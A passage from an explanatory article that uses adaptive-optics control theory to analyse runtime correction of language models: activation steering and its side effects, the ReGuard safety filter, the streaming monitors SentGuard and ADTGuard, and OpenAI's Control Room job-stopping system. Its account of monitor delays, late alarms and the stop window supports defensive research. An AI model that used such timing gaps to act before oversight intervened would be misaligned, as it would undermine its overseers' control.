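Suppose that in the toy case movement in the second activation costs four times as much as movement in the first. The shortest change, (−0.6, −0.8), then does damage of 0.36 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.92. The change (−1.15, −0.38) also brings the reading down to 5. It is about a fifth longer, but its damage is only 1.92. (The toy case leaves out a condition in the full method, which keeps the length of the activation vector fixed.)

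Nobody has a list of all the features to protect, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the activations that ordinary text produces, and changes along directions the model uses heavily count as more damaging. On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell as the damage calculated this way rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. When simple vector addition successfully steered another model 30–40% of the time, that model's performance on unrelated tasks fell by 10–20%. At the same success rate, the team's method was up to 20% more accurate than vector addition and added 0.9–4% overhead to running the model.

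### Measuring the side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured a rough counterpart of the interaction matrix for three open models. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and admitting uncertainty, and looked for a steering direction for each. In each model, about 50 of the directions reliably changed the intended behaviour.

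The team then applied each working direction at five strengths to 96 prompts, drew four replies each time, and had a separate language model score every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores. The slope measures how much the second behaviour changes as steering of the first gets stronger. Together the slopes form a matrix, which took about 128,000 replies per model to fill.

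Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. On the smallest model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected 9.

Many of the effects were asymmetric. When two behaviours each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check measures the angle between two steering directions, but it cannot detect this asymmetry because the angle is the same whichever direction comes first. The angle explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

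Inverting this matrix, as astronomers invert theirs, would be difficult. A single pattern, running from elaborate replies to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance, and the whole matrix behaved as if it had fewer than five independent patterns. Dozens of differently named steering directions therefore had largely the same few effects. An engineer trying to change one behaviour without changing the other 66 would amplify noise, as an astronomer does when two actuators are nearly identical.

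Ong and colleagues found a way to forecast part of the matrix without any steering. They learned from ordinary text how activations at one layer relate to activations a few layers later, used that relationship to carry the steering direction forward, and read the result with a probe for each behaviour. Among the tenth of effects forecast to be strongest, the predicted sign was right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. An operator could use such forecasts to choose which behaviours to test, but they are much too rough for calculating a correction. The scores are also uncertain. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, but human raters who did not know how the replies had been made reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

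Side effects on safety can be harder to anticipate. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models. Steering to reduce hallucination, or making things up, had modest and inconsistent benefits. It also shifted the models' agreement with political opinions, by amounts ranging from 25% to the right on one model to 28% to the left on another. Across all the interventions in the benchmark, social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, worsened most, by up to 76%.

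### Steering compared with a prompt

An operator who wants a different style or topic can ask for it in the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 target concepts. They measured how clearly each reply expressed the concept and how much the model worsened on eleven other measures, including fluency, mathematics and social bias. No method that changed activations expressed the concept better than a well-written prompt without causing larger side effects overall. Stronger steering generally made the concept clearer and the side effects larger.

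The figures below are for the smaller model. Both quantities use a scale from 0 to 2, and the loss of relevance measures how far replies drifted from the user's request.

| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
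| A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Adding the difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A-PSR produced the strongest effect, which a prompt could not match, so steering is still useful where the target matters most. The simplest steering vector was worse than the prompt on every measure in the table. The losses also tended to grow in languages other than English, even though steering often worked about as well there. Yang and colleagues did not include the smallest-change rule, which should cause fewer side effects on text already inside the band. Whether it beats a prompt overall is an open question.

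### From blocking to recovery

Blocking a reply avoids these side effects, since the user never receives the altered text. Refusing is usually acceptable when a chatbot is asked about weapons, but it may not be for an agent, a model that takes actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model steering a car towards an obstacle, where refusing to act causes the crash. They propose replacing the dangerous action with a safe one, using a technique from robotics called a safety filter.

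A safety filter combines a monitor, a fallback policy for getting out of danger, and a switching rule. The monitor scores each action the main model proposes. If the score is positive, the switching rule allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from the fallback policy.

The score depends on a margin ℓ, the distance to failure. For a car this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cost of the cart. The value of a situation z is

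V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ ]

or how far from failure the agent can stay at its closest approach if it does everything right from now on. The monitor scores an action by taking the margin one step later, or the best value available from there, whichever is smaller. A car 2 metres from an obstacle has a margin of 2. If its best remaining route passes within half a metre, the value is 0.5, and if every remaining route ends in a collision, the value is already negative.

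An agent that can make only a few corrections needs to look ahead before choosing the first. Suppose a shopping cart holds items costing $30, $20, $20, $15 and $10, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. Removing the $30 item and a $20 item leaves $45. Removing the $10 item first also lowers the total, but the lowest total the agent can then reach is $55, which is over budget.

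Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning in a simulator that revealed the true outcomes. Their filter, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and needs no access to the main model's weights, so one filter can protect several models.

### The driving test

In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles towards the right-hand side of a road. At each step the model received the car's position and its distances to the obstacles and edges, then chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. The team first let each recovery policy drive the whole way.

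| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained step by step on that guardrail's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained step by step on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a guardrail that received exact coordinates instead of text. The general-purpose models did much worse, but they weren't trained on the task and are no longer current, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

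The monitor made very few false alarms, flagging as unsafe only 1% of the actions from which the best possible driver could still have recovered. But its true-negative rate was only 0.56, meaning that it approved 44% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy failed. It was fairly accurate about whether the car could still be saved, but it overestimated the fallback policy's ability to save it.

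### Why a good recovery policy did not help a short-sighted monitor

The team next used the guardrails as filters, so that a Llama model drove and the guardrail took over only when its monitor raised an alarm. For comparison, they trained a version of the Llama Guard classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This classifier had no fallback policy, so it stopped the simulation when it predicted a crash, which is not an option for a real car at speed. It had the lowest failure rate, but the car reached the goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

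The team tried giving Llama Guard each of the two step-by-step policies as a recovery policy. Neither raised the success rate substantially, although one had succeeded 81.9% of the time on its own.

Llama Guard raised the alarm too late. It had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash immediately, but a car often becomes impossible to save several steps earlier. If the car needs three steps to turn clear of an obstacle and the alarm comes one step before impact, no driver can avoid the crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every Llama model tested because its monitor had learned to raise the alarm while its own fallback policy could still act. A monitor and an actuator that work well separately may therefore be useless together, so engineers need to test them as a pair.

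### Shopping and driver advice

The shopping test used a simulated website, set a $50 budget, and allowed at most five removals before checkout. ReGuard finished under budget on 7 of 8 starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well with no special training, and three small Llama models each succeeded on 4 or 5. With eight carts, these differences are only suggestive.

In the last test, ReGuard gave a driver spoken-style advice instead of controlling the car. A second language model played the driver, either as an ordinary person or as a stubborn one who listens only when the advice sounds urgent. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the stubborn driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to suit its wording to the listener. For the stubborn driver, for instance, it stressed the danger and wrote the recommended action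 in capitals. But the team had supplied the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured how well it persuaded a simulated driver and gives little evidence of whether it would have known what to advise.

ReGuard also has no formal guarantee of safety, and it needs a simulator that detects failures reliably. A car's distance from an obstacle is easy to simulate, but nobody has a comparable simulator for the consequences of bad medical or legal advice. Each filter enforces one fixed definition of failure, so a new safety rule would require new training.

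### Inverting an error and replacing an output

The mirror restores a wave that existed before the air distorted it. When ReGuard overrules "go straight" with "turn left", it substitutes a new instruction that can't be recovered from the first. The correct action came from 66 hours of training in a simulator, and the filter would have chosen the same action whatever the main model had proposed.

Steering has the same difficulty in a less obvious form. When the smallest-change rule lowers a reading from 10 to 5, it moves the activations to the nearest point where the probe reads 5, which may not be where they would have been without the mistake. For a telescope, the corresponding point is known because the wavefront was flat before it reached the atmosphere. For a language model, it is usually unknown and often doesn't exist. If a model never learned a drug's correct dose, for example, it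 has no correct answer to recover, and changing its activations can at best make it refuse or express doubt.

Some errors do come close to the optical case. In the experiments by Ravulapalli and colleagues, when the model produced a wrong word, the right one was often still present in the activations, and steering towards it repaired many of the mistakes. Errors caused by unlucky sampling can also be recoverable. If a model gives the right answer seven times in ten, a fresh attempt will probably produce it, although the system still needs a way to recognise it. Resampling would not help with the errors that Tan and colleagues found models repeating in every sample.

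Replacing a bad output is sometimes as good as restoring the right one. Any safe route will do for a passenger, even if a flawless version of the model would have chosen a different one, and a refusal is enough when someone asks for help building a weapon. Restoring the right output matters when the user needs one particular answer, such as a dose, a date or a working line of code. Before trying to steer a model towards that answer, an engineer can check whether the model contains it by sampling many times or by training a probe to pick it out from the model's activations. If neither method finds the answer, it will probably have to come from outside the model, such as from a database or a person.

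## Delay and gain: correcting before the output is final

Even an accurate correction can fail if it comes too late. By the time a deformable mirror moves, the wind has replaced some of the air that the sensor measured. Similarly, a user may have read a sentence before a monitor flags it. Astronomers can calculate how much error a delay adds and how strongly the mirror should respond, and some of their reasoning also applies to text.

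### The integrator

Most adaptive optics systems use a controller called an integrator:

c(k+1) = c(k) + g·e(k)

Here c(k) is an actuator's command in frame k, e(k) is the residual in that frame, and g is the gain. If the error is a steady 100 nanometres and the gain is 0.5, the residuals are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, because each cycle multiplies the residual by 1 − g. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. With a gain between 1 and 2, the mirror overshoots but still settles, and above 2 the error grows.

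The command is g times the sum of all past residuals, so engineers call the controller an integrator. Once the residual reaches zero, the sum stops changing and the mirror holds its shape. A controller that used only the latest residual, c(k+1) = g·e(k), could keep the mirror bent only while some error remained. With a gain of 0.5, a 100-nanometre distortion would leave an error of about 67 nanometres, because the mirror would remove only half that amount, or about 33.

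### One extra frame of delay

These figures assume that the mirror has its new shape by the next frame. In practice, the camera needs time to collect light and read out its pixels, and the computer needs time to calculate. If that takes one frame longer, each command depends on an older residual:

c(k+1) = c(k) + g·e(k−1)

The same steady error of 100 nanometres then behaves as follows.

| Gain | Residual in successive frames, in nanometres |
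|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100, 100, 75, 50, 31, 19, 11, 6 |
| 0.5 | 100, 100, 50, 0, −25, −25, −12.5, 0 |
| 1 | 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, 100 |
| 1.2 | 100, 100, −20, −140, −116, 52, 191, 129 |

At a gain of 0.5, the mirror reaches the right shape in the fourth frame and then moves past it, because the controller is still responding to the 50 nanometres it measured one frame earlier. The swings die away at this gain, continue forever at a gain of 1, and grow above 1 until the actuators reach their limits. One extra frame of delay halves the highest stable gain, from 2 to 1, and a second lowers it to about 0.62.

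### How fast the air changes

Real turbulence keeps moving while the loop settles. Astronomers usually treat it as a fixed pattern that the wind carries across the telescope. With a wind of 10 metres a second and a Fried parameter of 10 cm, the pattern moves by one Fried parameter every 10 milliseconds.

The standard measure of this speed is the Greenwood frequency. For a single layer of turbulence it is

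f_G = 0.427 v/r₀

where v is the wind speed. In this example it is about 43 Hz. The error that the delay leaves in the image, called the lag error, is

σ² = (f_G/f)^(5/3)

where f is the loop's bandwidth, roughly the fastest variation that the mirror can still follow. With a bandwidth of 50 Hz, the lag error at 500 nanometres is (42.7/50)^(5/3), or 0.77 radians squared. Lag alone then limits the Strehl ratio to about 0.46. At 2,200 nanometres, the same error in the wavefront's height is a 4.4 times smaller phase error. The variance falls by a factor of 19, to 0.04, and the limit rises to 0.96. Doubling the bandwidth to 100 Hz would raise the limit in green light to 0.78.

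### Choosing between lag and noise

A higher gain reduces the lag, but it also makes the mirror follow the sensor's random errors more closely. Suppose the wavefront at one point drifts by 10 nanometres per frame. The mirror can keep pace only if the gain times the residual equals 10, so the residual settles at 10/g. Noise has the opposite effect. If each reading has random noise of variance N, a loop with one extra frame of delay adds an error to the mirror's shape with variance

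N g(1 + g) / [(1 − g)(2 + g)]

The table below combines the two errors for a bright star, with noise of 40 nanometres per reading, and for a star nine times fainter, with noise of 120 nanometres. The errors are independent, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Gain | Lag error (nm) | Noise error, bright star (nm) | Total, bright star (nm) | Noise error, faint star (nm) | Total, faint star (nm) |
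|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 29 | 104 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 17 | 44 | 52 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 31 | 37 | 93 | 95 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 55 | 57 | 166 | 166 |

Of these four gains, 0.5 is best for the bright star and 0.25 for the faint one. At 0.75 the loop is still stable, but it amplifies the noise, so the mirror's error is larger than the error in a single reading.

### Two systems in practice

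*Current status of PAPYRUS* (Muslimov, Levraud and colleagues, 2021) gives an error budget for a low-cost adaptive optics system that students and young researchers designed for a 1.52-metre telescope in France. At 635 nanometres, the mirror's limited number of actuators contributed 0.6 radians squared of error, and delay contributed 5.9 in the strongest winds, about 7 metres a second. The team left out noise because it planned to use only bright stars.

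The delay error was so large because the loop's bandwidth was far below its frame rate. The camera took 300 frames a second and the total delay was two frames, which corresponds to the case with one extra frame above. The team set the gain at 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and estimated the bandwidth as

B = (F/2π) √[g/(1 + 2τF)]

where F is the frame rate and τF is the delay in frames. That works out to only about 12 Hz. The team planned to use a faster computer, running at 500 frames a second or more. At 500, with the same two-frame delay, the bandwidth would be about 21 Hz and the delay error about 2.1 radians squared, still more than three times the error from the actuators. Buying a mirror with more actuators would therefore have been a poor use of money.

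The best gain differs between patterns of error and changes during the night. *Advances in control of a Pyramid Single Conjugate Adaptive Optics system* (Agapito, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the gain is set on the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona, which uses a mirror to correct up to 500 such patterns. The older method tried a range of gains for a few seconds before each observation, chose one for each of three groups of patterns, and kept those values throughout. The new method gives every pattern its own gain. A program reconstructs the uncorrected error from past commands and residuals, calculates how much of it would have remained at each possible gain, and picks the gain that would have left the least. It updates the gains about every five seconds. As a precaution, it moves each gain only halfway towards 90% of the calculated value.

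On one star, the new method reached a Strehl ratio of 65% at 1,646 nanometres, and the old one reached 61%. The ratio varied by about 2.5 percentage points within each set of images, and the team tested the methods one after the other, so the benefit appears real but small.

The telescope's pyramid sensor makes the stability limit harder to stay within. The effective gain is the controller's gain times the sensor's optical gain. The optical gain depends on how well the loop is correcting the turbulence. With a controller gain of 1.5 and an optical gain of 0.5, the effective gain is 0.75, and a loop with one extra frame of delay is stable. If the air then becomes calmer and the optical gain rises to 0.8, the effective gain becomes 1.2 and the loop goes unstable, even though no setting has changed. The new method therefore estimates the optical gain at every update.

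A shorter delay can also cause problems. After an upgrade cut the delay in correcting the overall tilt from 3.1 to 2.1 milliseconds, the faster loop began to excite a 127 Hz vibration in the structure that supports the mirror, so the team had to keep the tilt gain at about 0.2. It then replaced the tilt integrator with a filter that combines several past readings and commands. The filter followed slow movements more closely without exciting the vibration. The average Strehl ratio rose from 49% to 72% in similar air, a much bigger improvement than the one from optimising the gains.

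### Why text gets only one correction

The integrator can make up for a weak correction because the sensor keeps measuring nearly the same error. An ordinary language model, however, appends each token once and doesn't change it in later steps.

Suppose a model writes "take 500" when the correct dose is 50 milligrams, and a monitor flags the error at the next token. Steering can now affect only the rest of the sentence. The model might add a correction, but the reader sees both numbers, and a program that extracts doses from the text may use the wrong one.

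When text becomes final depends on how the operator releases it. The operator's software can delete a sampled token and sample again, but this does little good once the user has read the token. An agent's action becomes final when the software carries it out, for example by sending an email.

A telescope can't take back light either. During each frame, imperfectly corrected light reaches the camera before the next command is ready. But a long exposure adds up thousands of frames, so a blur lasting 10 milliseconds affects only 0.025% of a 40-second exposure. In a chatbot's reply, one sentence may contain all the harm, and adding harmless sentences after it doesn't reduce that harm.

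### Holding text back until a monitor has checked it

Operators can hold new text in a buffer until a monitor has approved it. The safest buffer holds the whole reply, but at 40 tokens a second, a user would wait four seconds for a 160-token reply and much longer for a detailed report.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back the model's output about a sentence at a time. While the user reads one sentence, the monitor checks the next and the model writes the one after that. The monitor is a language model with 4 billion parameters. At each check, it reads the user's request and the whole reply so far.

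An average reply in their timing test had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, only the last check adds delay, provided each one finishes before the model completes another piece. At 160 tokens a second, a piece takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the monitor keeps up and the added delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the monitor falls slightly behind and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The team estimated these times by replaying stored replies and didn't include the wait for the first sentence.

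Averaged across five benchmarks, the monitor caught about 80% of unsafe replies at the first sentence and 90.5% within two. When it catches a reply at the second sentence, the user has already received the first, although that sentence may be a harmless introduction.

Training on incomplete replies improved early detection. On one benchmark, a version trained only on complete replies caught 54% of unsafe ones at the first sentence. Adding replies cut off at different sentences to the training data raised this to 83%.

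### Why most alarms would be false

The monitor also flagged 7.41% of safe replies. Yu and colleagues count a safe reply as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point, so this rate is per reply, not per check. Frequent checking makes a low per-reply rate hard to achieve. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.48% per check would produce a rate of 7.4% over 16 checks.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare harmful replies are. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 replies include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches about 90 of them within two sentences. It also flags 7.41% of the 99,900 safe replies, or about 7,400, so only 1.2% of the replies it flags are harmful.

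The share of alarms that are real would probably be higher in public use, because safety benchmarks contain many safe replies about sensitive subjects. The false-positive rate varied from 4.5% to 15.2% across the five benchmarks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. If the false-positive rate were also 0.05%, about 64% of the alarms would be real.

A noisy reading does less damage in a telescope than in a monitor that blocks replies. With a gain of 0.5, the telescope's mirror moves by half of the false error, and later frames reveal the mistake. The monitor acts at full strength on a single score, and no later measurement reveals that a blocked reply was safe. Raising the alarm threshold is somewhat like lowering the gain. The monitor then responds to fewer random fluctuations but takes longer to respond to real harm.

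The buffer also lets the system respond more gently, by holding the text while a slower and more accurate monitor rechecks it. If that monitor cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed all the real ones, about 55% of the remaining alarms would be real. That estimate is optimistic, since two monitors tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### An alarm after the harm has begun

Checking more often reduces one kind of delay. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it. Its monitor is a small network that chooses four of the main model's layers for each token and reads their activations. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the monitor added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, so a 1,024-token reply took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3.

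In one test, a user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The monitor's score rose gradually as the model produced its suggestions, and first crossed the threshold at token 105. The system withheld that token and stopped, which prevented six more taunts, but the 104 tokens it had already released contained four. Wei and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a successful intervention, so it doesn't show how often the alarm comes this late.

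The monitor had checked all 104 tokens in time, but it released them because the evidence was still too weak to cross the threshold. A longer buffer would have helped, though faster hardware would not. At the speed in the timing test, holding back 105 tokens would take a little over two seconds.

The usual scores do not measure this kind of delay. Wei and colleagues point out that their main streaming score counts a harmful reply as detected whether the alarm comes at the beginning or near the end. An operator who wants to know how much harmful text gets through has to measure that separately. In the driving test, some alarms also came too late for any recovery policy to prevent a crash.

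Training a monitor to flag harm earlier can cause more false alarms. Wei and colleagues had labels only for whole replies. When they labelled every token of a harmful reply as harmful, including harmless opening words, the monitor missed 10 of 533 harmful replies but flagged 137 of 467 safe ones. They then used the monitor's own scores from earlier rounds of training to estimate where the harm began, and lowered the labels before that point. This reduced false alarms to 38 but increased misses to 31.

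Models that write out their reasoning before they answer leave time for correction, because mistakes in the reasoning appear before the answer is final. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted an ordinary language model to check each reasoning step as it appeared. This monitor looked for six kinds of fault, including misread questions, calculation errors and endless loops, and stopped the reasoning at the first one. It located the start of the unsafe reasoning with 92% accuracy and let about 98% of valid reasoning run uninterrupted. Attacks that hijack the reasoning to force a wrong answer succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Stopping the reasoning prevents a bad answer, but the system still has to try again or tell the user that it failed.

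### PID Steering: feedback across layers

Steering can act before a token is final, because the activations pass through many layers before the model chooses the token. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply a standard industrial controller to the layers. Its three terms are proportional, integral and derivative, hence the name PID Steering:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

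Here k numbers the layers, u(k) is the vector the method adds to the activations, and the K's are gains. The error r(k) is the difference between the average activations at layer k for examples with the desired behaviour and for examples without it. If one component of the error is 4, 2 and 1 at three successive layers, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third layer's correction is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55.

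Many earlier steering methods amount to using only the proportional term. Using this term alone leaves a lasting error if each layer pushes the activations back. For example, if steering halves the error at each layer and the layer then adds 1, the error settles at 2. The integral term grows until it cancels most of this lasting error. The derivative term reduces the correction when the error is shrinking, which limits overshoot.

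The team tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table compares the full method with a version that lacks the integral and derivative terms. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia.

| Model and steering | Toxic replies, by classifier | Toxic replies, by AI judge | MMLU score | Perplexity |
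|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, none | 4.17% | 13.42% | 53.1 | 13.98 |
| Gemma2-2B, proportional only | 0.68% | 3.23% | 51.8 | 14.92 |
| Gemma2-2B, PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 51.3 | 15.22 |
| Llama3-8B, none | 5.80% | 15.00% | 65.3 | 9.06 |
| Llama3-8B, proportional only | 1.21% | 5.09% | 64.2 | 9.83 |
| Llama3-8B, PID | 0.72% | 4.36% | 64.5 | 9.56 |

PID Steering reduced toxicity about eightfold, as measured by the classifier, but also modestly reduced the model's general ability. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the proportional term. Adding the integral and derivative terms helped by no more than the typical variation between runs.

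Nguyen and colleagues calculate the feedback controller's vectors in advance, layer by layer, from averages over the two sets of examples. The calculation takes account of the steering at earlier layers, so feedback does shape the vectors. But when a user sends a prompt, the controller adds the same vectors whatever the activations are. It does not measure the reply it is correcting, so it cannot detect whether that reply needs no correction or twice as much as another.

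The telescope equivalent would be measuring a permanent flaw in the main mirror and bending the deformable mirror once to cancel it. That helps with a constant flaw but doesn't correct for the changing air. Cheng and Amo Alonso's smallest-change rule is closer to a real-time loop because it uses the current activations.

### Models that revise before they commit

Diffusion language models resemble the optical loop more closely. They start with every position in the reply blank, or masked, and fill it in over a series of steps. Amo Alonso and Pavone contrast this gradual refinement with ordinary generation, in which each step extends a partial reply.

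*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes masked models that predict a token for every blank position at each step. The program commits some of those tokens as final and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. If a reply has 32 positions and the program commits one per step, the model makes one prediction for the position committed first and 32 for the position committed last.

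A controller can use the repeated predictions much as a telescope uses successive frames. It can make a small change, measure the effect on the prediction for a position, and adjust the next change. This works without an advance estimate of how strongly the model will respond. In a study of attacks on these models, Hashmi and colleagues found that feedback outperformed a fixed steering strength in some models but not all.

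The resemblance ends once a token is committed, because these models never change it afterwards. A telescope's loop can run all night, but a loop around a diffusion model must settle in the steps before commitment. With one extra step of delay and a gain of 0.5, the integrator in the table above takes four frames to reach zero for the first time, so it would do little for a position that the program commits after two.

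The prediction is also a poorer signal than a wavefront sensor's reading. It gives the probability of each possible token, and a wrong answer can have a high probability. Repeated measurement solves the timing problem, but the engineer still needs a reference for what the token should be.

### Slower loops

Adaptive optics combines loops that run at very different speeds. The Large Binocular Telescope's mirror moves more than 1,000 times a second when the star is bright, while the program that sets its gains works over several seconds. AI companies also have slower interventions that act on whole jobs instead of single tokens. Retraining is the slowest, and Amo Alonso and Pavone also count it as feedback because it changes the model's weights in response to past results.

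OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping models that run on the company's research computers. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At 50 tokens a second, a model could produce another 1,750 tokens in that time, enough for an agent to issue many commands.

When a monitor decides that a job must stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks to run the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. A cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions, delays the stop, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so those jobs can't run the models without supervision.

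The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the activity. In the slowest case those rules allow, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total delay. They matter much more when a monitor pauses a job automatically, as OpenAI's monitors can.

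An agent can delete files or send a message in far less than 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists other protections alongside monitoring, including sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A sandbox contains the effects of an agent's actions, much as a buffer holds back text, so the operator can discard them if the alarm comes late, provided that nothing has left the sandbox.

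## Correcting by a quality score when the error cannot be measured

The optical corrections described so far begin by measuring the distortion. A microscope focused deep inside brain tissue often can't do this, because too little unscattered light reaches a wavefront sensor. In sensorless adaptive optics, the operator instead changes the mirror's shape, scores the new image for sharpness or brightness, and keeps the change if the score rises. Engineers use a similar method on language models when they sample several answers and keep the one that scores highest.

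### The sharpness theorem

Muller and Buffington (1974), in *Real-Time Correction of Atmospherically Degraded Telescope Images Through Image Sharpening*, proposed correcting telescopes this way. The method needs a score that is highest when the image is right. One of theirs is

S = ∫ I²(x, y) dx dy

where I is the brightness at each point of the image. If four units of light fall on one pixel, S is 16. If the same light spreads evenly over four pixels, S is only 4. The total brightness is 4 in both cases, so it would not reveal the blur.

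Muller and Buffington proved that S reaches its maximum only when the distortion is gone, whatever the object looks like. This is because any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad to fine. A phase distortion at the telescope's aperture can lower each pattern's contrast but never raise it above its value in the perfect image, and S depends on the sum of the squared contrasts.

The proof assumes light of a single wavelength and an object small enough that light from every part of it crosses the same air. It also doesn't determine the image's position, because shifting the whole image doesn't change S.

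This method needs no guide star because it uses the target's own light, but it is slow. Muller and Buffington planned one movable segment for each 10 cm patch of the aperture, or about 2,000 for the Hale telescope. They estimated that the air changes in about 0.02 seconds, so adjusting the segments in turn would leave 10 microseconds for each. But *Correction of atmospheric distortion with an image-sharpening telescope* reports that a small telescope with six movable mirrors produced images about as sharp as its aperture allowed through 250 metres of turbulent air.

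Other plausible scores can fail. Suppose the object is two equally bright points, and the score is the brightness of the brightest pixel. In the correct image, each point has a brightness of 1. A distortion that splits each point into two half-bright copies, with the same spacing as the points, gives three points with brightnesses of ½, 1 and ½. Both images score 1, whereas S is 2 for the correct image and 1.5 for the distorted one. *Guidestar-free image-guided wavefront-shaping* (2020) describes this problem and reports that optimizing a score based on entropy sometimes produced an image with extra copies of the object. In *Wave front sensor-less adaptive optics based on sharpness metrics* (2017), only one of five sharpness scores correctly identified the sharp image for all seven modes tested.

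The right score also depends on the instrument. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive optics for optical microscopy*, note that total brightness works as a score in a two-photon microscope, where a blurred laser focus produces less fluorescence. It doesn't work in an ordinary widefield microscope, where blur spreads the light without changing the total.

### Three measurements for one mode

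With a suitable score, the operator can correct one mode at a time. *Subcellular three-dimensional imaging deep through multicellular thick samples by structured illumination microscopy* describes the usual procedure. The microscope takes three images, with the mode set to −a, 0 and +a on the mirror. The computer scores each image, fits a parabola to the three scores, and moves the mirror to the parabola's peak:

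x = a (S₊ − S₋) / [2(2S₀ − S₊ − S₋)]

Suppose the scores are 0.02, 0.92 and 0.82 at settings of −1, 0 and +1. The numerator is 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.8, and the denominator is 2 × (1.84 − 0.84) = 2, so the best setting is 0.4. The parabola through the three scores is S = 1 − 0.5(x − 0.4)², which predicts a score of 1 at 0.4 without the need to test that setting on the mirror.

The estimate is exact only if the score follows a parabola. If it follows a bell curve, exp(−(x − 0.4)²), the three scores are 0.14, 0.85 and 0.70, and the formula gives 0.32 instead of the correct 0.4. Repeating the procedure from the new setting reduces the error. *Fully refractive adaptive optics fluorescence microscope using an optofluidic wavefront modulator* (2020) describes another source of error, interaction between the modes, which can make the best setting for one depend on the others.

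Each mode needs two images of its own, and all the modes share the image at zero. Correcting N modes therefore takes at least 2N + 1 images, or 41 for 20 modes. Zhang and colleagues say the method suits up to tens of modes. It is usually slower than using a wavefront sensor, but many specimens hardly move while the microscope takes the images. It also avoids non-common-path errors, because the score comes from the final image.

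### Moving every actuator at once

Engineers who send laser beams through turbulent air need something faster. Strong variations in the beam's brightness can also make a wavefront sensor unreliable. Vorontsov, Carhart and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptive optics based on analog parallel stochastic optimization*, used a method now known as stochastic parallel gradient descent. The controller pushes every actuator at once by a small amount, up or down at random, and measures the change in the score, δJ. It then updates each actuator's setting u by

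u(new) = u + γ δJ δu

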